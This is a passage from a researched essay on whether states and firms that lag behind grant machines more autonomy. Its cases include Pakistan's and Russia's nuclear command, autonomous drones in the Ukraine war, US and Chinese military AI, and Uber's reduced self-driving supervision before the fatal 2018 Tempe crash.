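India, Pakistan's main adversary, has stronger conventional forces. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Pakistan has about 170 warheads. Some are for the Nasr, a short-range missile that Pakistan developed in response to "Cold Start", an alleged Indian plan for quick, limited invasions. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who long oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, said that Pakistan expected such an attack to involve eight or nine brigades (roughly 32,000 to 36,000 troops) within two to four days. A Pakistani official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016) says the Nasr gives leaders a proportionate way to respond to a small incursion.

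A missile that must stop an invasion within days has to be near the fighting, where Indian strikes or jamming could cut it off from headquarters. India might disable the missile by attacking communications if its crew needs a code from headquarters to fire, but letting the crew fire without one means a frightened officer could start a nuclear war.

Pakistan appears to keep tight control in peacetime. A former director of its weapons programme said in 2013 that Pakistan stores each warhead in three or four parts at different locations and assembles them only when a launch is needed. According to *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons*, Kidwai said in 2006 that Pakistan did not plan to delegate nuclear authority, but Pakistan didn't yet have the Nasr.

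The debate is about what happens once a crisis begins. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least the battlefield missiles must "fail deadly", meaning that crews could still launch them if communications break down. Narang expects Pakistan to assemble and disperse them early, possibly with few physical locks, although it might keep them in secure places until late in a war. Pakistan's officials could therefore be telling the truth when they deny delegating authority, even if crews would gain the ability to launch. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even when neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

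Pakistan is the best current candidate for a state that makes up for weakness by loosening control of its nuclear weapons, but the case depends on what outsiders infer it would do in a larger war. The brief war of May 2025 didn't settle whether it would do so. India hit several Pakistani military bases, and Pakistan's prime minister reportedly convened the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister later said the meeting never happened.

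### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. When President Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, he presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which it avoids by travelling underwater. Russian leaders fear that the United States could destroy many of their missiles with precise conventional strikes and intercept the rest.

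Poseidon's degree of autonomy is less clear. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, while the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow simple, fairly direct routes. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target, so a person would apparently still select the target and order the launch.

Russia's leaders might be unable to change their minds after launching Poseidon. Radio works poorly under water, and Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether Russia could recall the weapon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives in about half an hour, whereas Poseidon could destroy a city a day after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting.

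*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing. Poseidon, one such drone, is good evidence that a state worried about its ability to retaliate will try unusual weapons, much as Cabral's trailing firm takes a different research path from the leader. It is weaker evidence that such a state wants autonomy for its own sake, because any torpedo that crosses an ocean must largely steer itself.

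### Do insecure states automate more?

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's willingness to automate depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A secure state gains little from more speed, so the risk of accidents outweighs the benefit. An insecure state worries more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm, so it may accept that risk and automate its early warning, targeting or even launch procedures. It may also deploy uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles.

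Perimeter and Poseidon fit this argument, but they aren't an independent test of it, because Horowitz and colleagues use both as examples to develop it. Plans for bombers are a slightly better comparison. In 2016, the head of the US Air Force's bomber and missile command said he wanted a crew in the new B-21 bomber, particularly because of its nuclear mission. In 2012, a Russian general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Both statements are about the future, and neither commits a government to anything.

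North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. One would expect this from a weak state whose enemies might try to kill its leader, but the law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike.

China only partly fits this pattern. Its officials fear that their warning systems would miss a surprise attack, and it has invested heavily in AI to help its forces detect and respond to one. Yet Narang places China among the states that wait until very late to hand over the ability to launch. China is also expanding its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads towards 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. More warheads improve the chance that some survive a first strike, without giving any crew more freedom. A state that can afford this has less need to delegate, so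 poverty may be as important a reason to delegate as insecurity.

South Africa was weaker still and kept very tight control. It had six nuclear weapons, stored them in pieces, and required political, military and scientific representatives to be present for their assembly. It planned to reveal or test a weapon so that the United States would come to its aid, which didn't require soldiers who could launch on their own. How a state intends to use its weapons can therefore affect how much control it delegates more than its weakness does.

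Leaders who fear a coup have another reason to keep control, because an officer who can launch a nuclear weapon without permission threatens the government as well as the enemy. Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, gave the army chief total authority over the country's strategic weapons, according to *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Indian outlet The Wire. Kristensen and colleagues warn that Indian media often exaggerate or play down features of Pakistan's arsenal. Even if the account is accurate, the army chief could still delegate launch authority to field crews during a war.

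But fear of a coup can also make machines more attractive. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an automated force needs fewer people, so a leader could run it with a few trusted agents. The same fear can therefore lead a state to delegate less to officers and more to software. This is a serious problem for applying nuclear history to AI, because most of the evidence concerns officers.

A proposal from the United States is hard to explain by weakness alone. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) suggests that the country may need an automated response system based on AI. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, while new hypersonic missiles might leave a president six minutes at most. Under the proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the launch.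 It would have more autonomy than Perimeter is usually said to have, because no duty officer would make the final decision.

Lowther and McGiffin also discuss building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first on strategic warning, and putting adversaries under the same time pressure. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chooses. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks calls autonomous nuclear command "a recipe for disaster" and argues that they exaggerate the threat and expect too much of future automation. The proposal came from two analysts, not the government, but it suggests that fear of losing command can make automation attractive even in the strongest military power. That supports the mechanism Horowitz and colleagues describe, but not the idea that it affects only weaker states.

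States might also automate to make threats believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but an automated system would carry it out anyway. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat against countries that came to Estonia's aid. All three experiments gave some evidence that an automated nuclear threat was more credible or effective than one that humans would carry out, though the results were inconsistent.

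An aggressor with perfectly secure command could use automation in this way. But it would have to convince its opponent that the automation was real, and software is hard to display. The threat could also backfire, since an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending than an ambiguous one did.

The cases support the claim that fear of losing command gives a state a reason to delegate. This is narrower than the claim that states delegate to make up for weaker capability, and the fear is only loosely related to a state's rank. A rich state can often reduce it by protecting its leaders, hiding its missiles or building more of them, while a poor one may have few options besides delegating or accepting that its weapons might not fire. Hostility between states also matters, because delegating is worth the risk of an accident only if an attack seems likely.

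### Commitments to human control in 2026

The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Both are political statements with no means of verification. Russia, Pakistan and North Korea joined neither, although they are among the states with the strongest reasons to fear losing command of their forces or the ability to retaliate.

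These pledges are far from detailed rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must still turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and that AI could improve how they process and verify warnings of an attack. Using AI this way would not necessarily break a promise that a human will make the final decision.

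Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, wouldn't have broken such a promise either, because a duty officer had to launch the command rockets. But a person's presence doesn't guarantee real oversight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. A nuclear commander with a few minutes to decide could make the same mistake.

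The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, warns that countries are adding AI to nuclear systems before they have the safety frameworks to manage it. It calls on every nuclear-armed state to review how its systems could fail. A state could conduct such a review without revealing its secrets or waiting for a rival to agree.

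## Autonomous weapons in outmatched and short-handed armies

A weaker army may take the operator out of a weapon because it has too few people, because jamming cuts the operator's link to it, or because the enemy acts faster than a person can respond. None of these pressures depends on having weak AI, and they call for different kinds of autonomy. An army short of people wants one soldier to do the work of several. An army that faces heavy jamming needs weapons that can work without a signal, perhaps only for the last few hundred metres. Speed matters mainly in defence, when soldiers have seconds to shoot down a missile or drone.

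The war in Ukraine shows all three. Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, but Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out that its losses are starting to look high relative to its recruitment. Both armies jam drones heavily.

### What a drone does after it loses the link

The war relies heavily on small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by live video from the drone's camera. The video often fails just before impact. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and hills and buildings also block signals. The picture may also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think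 tank. A truck moving at 64 km/h travels 36 to 53 metres during that delay.

Terminal guidance deals with this by handing the final approach to software on the drone:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot confirms the target and switches on the lock, typically from up to a kilometre away and so outside the jammer's reach.
3. The software tracks the target and flies the drone towards it.
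4. If the link survives, some systems let the pilot make small corrections. If it doesn't, the drone carries on alone.

A person therefore still chooses what to attack. The pilot can't call off the strike after the link is lost, just as a gunner can't call back a shell after firing it. The loss of human control is smaller than the phrase "autonomous drone" suggests.

The reported gain in accuracy is large:

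| Who flies the final approach | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Most pilots | 10–20% |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Software, after a pilot has confirmed the target | 70–80% |

A unit needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12% success rate, and between one and two at 75%. That matches what CSIS heard from Ukraine, where units with the new guidance often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews, some with companies that make these systems, and not from a controlled trial. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

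The table also shows that software improves on a highly skilled pilot by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, and on an ordinary one by much more. Soldiers can learn to use the guided systems in half an hour to a day. So terminal guidance makes up for a shortage of trained pilots, which is a different weakness from poor AI.

Jamming lowers the standard that the software has to meet. Suppose a pilot with a clear picture would hit with probability *p*, the link fails before impact with probability *j*, and a drone without a link misses. Software that hits with probability *m* then does better than the pilot if

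*m* > (1 − *j*)*p*

In a hypothetical example, a pilot who hits 60% of the time on a clear link would hit only 15% of the time if jamming broke three links in four. Software that hits 20% of the time would do better than that pilot, though nobody would use it if there were no jamming. An army may therefore hand control to a mediocre system because its enemy jams well, regardless of which side has the better AI.

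Russia has made the same choice with the Molniya, a cheap plane of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. The operator picks a target, and if the signal fails, the drone keeps following whatever stands out by contrast and movement, without recognising what kind of object it is. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, reports that every mass-produced Molniya carries basic AI functions. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the much more expensive Lancet.

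Armies can also overcome jamming while keeping a human pilot. A fibre-optic drone trails a long cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that by September 2026 these made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and limits how long the drone can fly and how much explosive it can carry. Still, a force short of soldiers and under severe jamming mostly chose drones that a person controls until impact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jamming forces armies to use autonomous drones.

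### Drones that choose their own targets

Full autonomy in this war means that software makes the final choice of target. In March 2025, CSIS judged that the technology wasn't ready and that nobody was using it on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) took a similar view that June. By April 2026, CSIS had concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

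The V2U is an attack drone with a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Those that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile networks, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have been choosing their targets during the flight. The drone carries a small Nvidia computer that runs YOLOv5, an open-source program for recognising objects in images.

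In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves, but V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

The best-documented case is a strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out a target such as a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building, exploded, and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

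The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, that none in the group of about six was transmitting, and that their code showed which kinds of target they could recognise. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, though the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers from two other drones. But a person chose the petrol station, and the software acted on its own only in the last part of the attack. The fatal mistake seems to have been in flying, not in recognising the target.

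A drone that flies without a radio link resists jamming and can also be harder to detect. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) warned that the new Molniyas might get past conventional drone detectors. An army could remove the operator's link solely to avoid detection.

Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons. The head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and attacked any target they found in a set area. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This account comes from the manufacturer and doesn't show whether the drones did better than pilots would have. A Ukrainian commander said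 that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. Meduza reports that Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

In the second half of 2026, the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both testing full autonomy, and Russia had probably gone further in using it, though it was still the exception. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, described Ukrainian pilots in June as flying by hand until the last stretch of the flight, and doubted that full autonomy was militarily desirable even where possible. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported in October that autonomy was growing on both sides.

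Attacks without soldiers can make weapons seem more autonomous than they are. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered them all remotely. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a later assault that Russian drones defeated. Remote control keeps soldiers out of danger, but it saves little labour if every robot needs its own operator.

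### Behind in AI, or in something else?

Russia looks like a good example of substitution. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts Russia three to five years behind in AI. Under its national strategy, Russia aims to raise its computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030, and its developers mostly adapt open models from the West and China instead of training large ones from scratch. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, describes the country as behind in frontier models but becoming a leader in applying machine learning to war.

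But a drone doesn't need frontier AI to recognise propane tanks. Anyone can download YOLOv5, and the Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the part in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. Ukrainian companies also run small models on cheap chips. It isn't clear that Russia is behind Ukraine in the kind of AI these weapons use.

Russia may also tolerate more autonomy because other people suffer when its drones make mistakes. When a Russian drone attacks the wrong target in Zaporizhzhia, the victims are Ukrainian. Ukraine fights mostly on its own land, so if one of its own drones attacks anything in its path, it might kill Ukrainian soldiers or civilians. This is similar to the earlier calculation about human review, in which a firm that bore only a small share of the damage could profit from releasing an unreliable system.

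Ukraine's main weakness is a shortage of soldiers. CSIS calls removing soldiers from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's army. The country can buy good AI from Western companies. LB.ua mentions that one brigade has used Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, the company of former Google head Eric Schmidt. If a shortage of soldiers were the strongest reason to let machines choose targets, one would expect Ukraine to have fielded such weapons before Russia. The public evidence suggests that Russia did so first, although either side could have hidden earlier attempts.

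Weak technology can also prevent an army from delegating. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company that depends on state contracts, promoted plans for drone swarms in 2021. Two years later it announced that it would develop the swarm software with a partner, and CSIS found no evidence that the swarms ever reached the battlefield. By August 2025, industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Kronshtadt had a strong incentive to offer autonomy but apparently couldn't make it work, as the complement claim would predict.

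The war therefore gives better evidence about the effects of jamming and rivalry than about the effect of being behind in AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely replace human targeting, but both armies face those incentives. Testing whether being behind leads an army to grant weapons more autonomy would require comparing the error rates of Russian and Ukrainian systems, to see whether Russia fields weapons that Ukraine would consider too unreliable.

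### Can autonomy make up for a smaller army?

An offset strategy uses one kind of advantage to cancel an enemy's advantage of a different kind. The case for autonomy as a cheap offset is that a rising or poor power can't match a rival's aircraft carriers or decades of experience in training crews, but it can buy commercial chips and build drones in large numbers. The first Molniya drones reportedly cost about $300 each, so the price of one $50,000 Lancet would buy more than 160 of them. With better optics and a satellite link, a Molniya costs around $5,000, a tenth of the price of a Lancet.

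Numbers matter a great deal under a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, the strength of a force is

*strength* = *E* × *N*²

where *N* is the number of units and *E* is how effective each one is. An army outnumbered two to one must make each unit four times as effective to draw level. Raising a drone's success rate from 20% to 80% would achieve that. Once the enemy fits the same guidance, however, the smaller army is back where it started.

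Autonomy could do more by raising *N*. Suppose a force has plenty of drones but few operators. If each operator could launch four drones at once instead of one, the force's strength would rise sixteenfold under this rule. Terminal guidance hardly raises *N*, because the pilot still has to find each target and is free only for the last moments of the flight. Drones that find their own targets would remove this limit on how many each operator can launch. So a shortage of people gives an army a stronger reason to stop confirming targets than jamming does, even if Ukraine hasn't yet acted on it at scale. The rule is very crude, though, and a larger army could multiply its drones in the same way.

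Scholars disagree about who gains. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone*, T. X. Hammes, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps have argued that autonomous weapons will tend to favour weaker or poorer forces, including insurgents. States have more targets, such as officials, infrastructure and tanks, and software can identify these more easily than insurgents in a crowd. Swarms may overwhelm a few excellent weapons. Insurgents may also accept error rates that a democracy wouldn't, which would let them use worse systems. That last argument is close to the claim that actors behind in AI compensate by granting systems more autonomy, but it depends on insurgents tolerating more harm, not on their wanting to catch up.

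The article gives several reasons why this may not settle the matter. A rich government that fears casualties could use autonomous systems to send fewer troops abroad, and to watch large areas for smugglers and ambushes, where mistakes do less harm than in an attack. Performance in combat may depend on private training data that insurgents lack. Countermeasures could also come to favour whoever can afford them. In the late 19th century some French naval thinkers expected cheap torpedo boats to end the dominance of large fleets, but navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and destroyers.

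The disagreement is largely about whether additional drones bring diminishing returns. If twenty drones are barely more useful than two, a rich army gains little from buying more and a poor one catches up. If their value keeps rising with their number, as Lanchester's rule implies, the richer army has the advantage. Evidence from Ukraine supports both views. A guidance module from one Ukrainian company costs only $50 to $100, which almost any armed group could afford, but Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, which very few could. Only 10,000 of that year's drones, about half a percent, were AI-enhanced.

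Even if a weapon favours weaker armies, stronger ones may adopt it faster. The substitution claim depends on which armies grant their weapons more autonomy, not on which armies benefit from it.

### Weak commanders and distrustful rulers in China and elsewhere

Chinese military writers hope AI can compensate for a different weakness, the quality of their officers. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Its military press complains of "five incapables": some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Dennis Blasko's *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) collects such criticisms.

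Software that analyzes the battlefield and recommends a plan would be an obvious way to make up for weak commanders, but the software would have to be good. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) describes how AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 impressed Chinese strategists, who saw it as a sign that AI could outdo human commanders. Some expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up with, which is the "singularity" of the title.

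Much of this writing concerns advice to commanders, and a general who receives better advice can still make every decision. The danger is that commanders will rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. An officer who can't judge a situation can't judge the software's assessment of it either, so the weakest commanders would scrutinize its recommendations the least.

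There is also good evidence of reluctance in China. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and political commissars share authority with commanders, which fits badly with weapons that act on their own. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems they didn't consider trustworthy enough. These experts want better AI before they rely on it, as the complement claim predicts. But journal articles aren't military policy, so neither the hopes nor the doubts expressed in them show what China would do in a war.

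In 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said he expected authoritarian governments to move towards complete automation because they saw people as the weak link and didn't trust them. He cited Soviet plans for an automated system to find and strike targets, and argued that America's advantage lay in combining machines with people it trusted.

Distrust of soldiers could plausibly lead a regime to adopt autonomous weapons. Fear of a coup can make machines attractive in conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, and autonomy takes discretion away from junior officers and gives it to whoever programs the weapon. But Russia, the best current example, doesn't fit this explanation well. If Russia's use of autonomy came mainly from the Kremlin's distrust of soldiers, one would expect the government to have led its development. Instead, volunteers developed the Molniya drone in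 garages, and the government paid to expand production only after the drone had proved effective at the front, while Kronshtadt's centralised designs failed. CSIS attributes Russia's progress to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy casualties.

Iran shows that an autocracy can also respond to weakness by trusting its soldiers. Under a doctrine called "mosaic defence" (Michael Connell, *Iran's Military Doctrine*, 2010), its Revolutionary Guards reorganised into 31 regional commands so that each could keep fighting if an invader cut it off from Tehran. This delegated authority in advance to people, so a study that counted only autonomous weapons would miss it.

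### The leader that wanted autonomy first

The United States is the hardest case for the substitution claim. It made autonomy central to its strategy while it led the world in AI, and the reasons it gave were numbers and the erosion of its lead in other weapons.

American planners count Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons as the first offset. The second, from the 1970s, consisted of precision weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft. Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third in November 2014 because China and Russia had begun to acquire similar technology. Work, who led the effort, built it around AI and autonomy. His list included machines that learn from large amounts of data, software that helps people decide, crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together, and networked weapons that can keep working under electronic attack.

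In August 2023, Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a US initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and the stated purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Press reports indicate that the Pentagon had fielded hundreds by the deadline, so the announcement is better evidence of what the United States wanted than of what it could do.

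The United States was thus behind in mass and turned to autonomy to catch up, but it led in AI. That lead was a reason to expect the plan to work, and a country with poor software would have had less reason to rely on autonomous drones. The American case therefore counts against the strict form of the conjecture, in which actors use autonomy to make up for weak AI, but supports a looser form, in which they use it to make up for whatever they lack.

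Replicator's thousands of drones could also have had less freedom to kill than a few dozen V2Us, because a drone that finds its own way and coordinates with others can still leave the decision to attack to a person. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though that wording doesn't require a person to approve each target.

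Rich militaries have long let weapons fire by themselves when people would be too slow. Since 1980, the US Navy has used Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. No sailor could aim in time, and there are usually few bystanders at sea for the gun to hit by mistake. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law hopes to build something similar for land, sentry drones that would take off by themselves to stop drones attacking a trench. The world's strongest navy and a short-handed army arrived at much the same idea because an incoming weapon leaves both only seconds to respond.

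Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, acknowledged in 2016 that rivalry might change American policy. He said the United States wouldn't let a machine decide to kill, except where events move faster than a person can react, but that a competitor might be more willing to delegate and the country would then have to decide how to compete. An actor that is ahead may loosen its own controls if it expects a rival that is behind to be reckless, as in some of the race models.

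Public opinion may make this easier. Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments with Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He found that people became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Earlier polls had found wide opposition, but they had asked about the weapons without any context.

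These were answers to hypothetical questions, and voters don't decide how much a weapon may do on its own. The experiments varied whether an enemy was developing such weapons but not whether the United States was behind. They suggest that a government could win support for more autonomy by pointing to a rival's robots even when its own were better.

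## How leaders and followers in self-driving cars removed the driver

Anyone on the street can see whether someone is in a car's driver's seat, whereas an army can keep secret how much autonomy it gives its weapons. Companies in the United States must also report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Outsiders can therefore compare how much oversight leading and trailing companies kept, and roughly how well their cars drove.

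Oversight takes several forms. A test operator sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A safety monitor rides along and can stop the car. Remote staff can help a car with nobody in charge on board, so "driverless" doesn't always mean unsupervised. In a car with driver assistance, the owner has to watch the road the whole time.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, leads in driverless miles and published safety results. Uber, Cruise and Tesla all trailed it.

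### Uber and the second operator

Uber set up its self-driving unit in 2015, and its wish to catch up is unusually well documented because Waymo sued it over trade secrets and lawyers questioned its executives in court. *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle* (CBS News) reports that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, agreed in a 2016 text that "second place is first looser" [sic]. The engineer Anthony Levandowski later wrote to him about a strategy "to take all the shortcuts we can find". *Kalanick Tells Jury Self-Driving Cars Are 'Winner-Take-All'* (Bayles, 2018) reports his testimony that leadership in driverless cars was an "existential" challenge for Uber. In testimony covered by Courthouse News, a former head of engineering recalled "getting beat up on real miles" by Google. But Kalanick left his post months before Uber cut its supervision, so none of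 this directly explains that decision.

Uber was certainly behind. 12News, summarising New York Times reporting, says Uber's cars in Arizona struggled to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's went about 5,600 miles in California. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the roads were different and, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Google's counts left out thousands of routine handovers. But Waymo's figure is about 430 times Uber's target. Even if Uber had counted 100 interventions for every one that Waymo would have counted, Waymo's cars would have gone about four times as far between interventions.

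The fullest account of how Uber supervised its test cars is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Each car originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel, after fitting a tablet that simplified the recording. Uber told investigators that combining the jobs let it run more test cars. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, as Morris (2018) notes in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*.

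Uber, like the rest of the industry, treated miles driven as a measure of progress. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees, reports that using one operator per car let the company log more miles without hiring twice as many people. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". An operator under pressure to log miles without intervening may hesitate to take the wheel when necessary.

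Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. If the car needed to brake very hard to avoid a crash, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the software would not brake at full permitted force to soften the impact.

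Business Insider reported that a product document set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration, and that two days later engineers announced they were disabling emergency manoeuvres. They said they did this because sudden braking or swerving could itself cause an accident. Some employees suspected that managers wanted a smooth ride for the new chief executive, who they feared might cancel the project.

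In one sense, this gave the machine less autonomy, because it left the most urgent decisions to the operator. But Uber had just removed one of the two people who might have noticed the danger and given the other an extra job. A measure of autonomy based only on what software is allowed to do would leave out this loss of oversight.

Five days before the fatal crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller warned executives that the company's self-driving cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Corbett 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He also wrote that they shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Sherman 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*) and asked Uber to put a second person back in each car (Leftlane News 2018, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before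 fatal accident*). Uber's records of cars in autonomous mode suggest a milder problem. They list 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

- 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.
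- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected Herzberg. It went on to classify her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it changed its mind it ignored where she had been before.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent and began its one-second wait.
- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

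An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its factory braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but separate track tests in Britain also showed that the Volvo could stop or slow sharply.

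The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors that it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had no safety division and rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at its operators. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are bad at watching for failures in automated systems and get worse as failures become rarer. A lone operator may therefore provide less oversight as the car improves.

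Uber fits the substitution claim in that it was far behind and cut supervision to drive more miles. But it wanted those miles to improve its system faster, and it had stopped carrying passengers by November 2017, so it wasn't offering customers more autonomy to make up for a worse car. Poor management could also explain much of what happened. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, which reanalyses the investigations, identifies structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk.

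Uber's next steps also count against a simple link between rank and oversight. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, kept Volvo's automatic braking on, and limited itself to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber restored these checks because someone had died, and nothing suggests that it had caught up with Waymo by then.

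### Cruise without a driver

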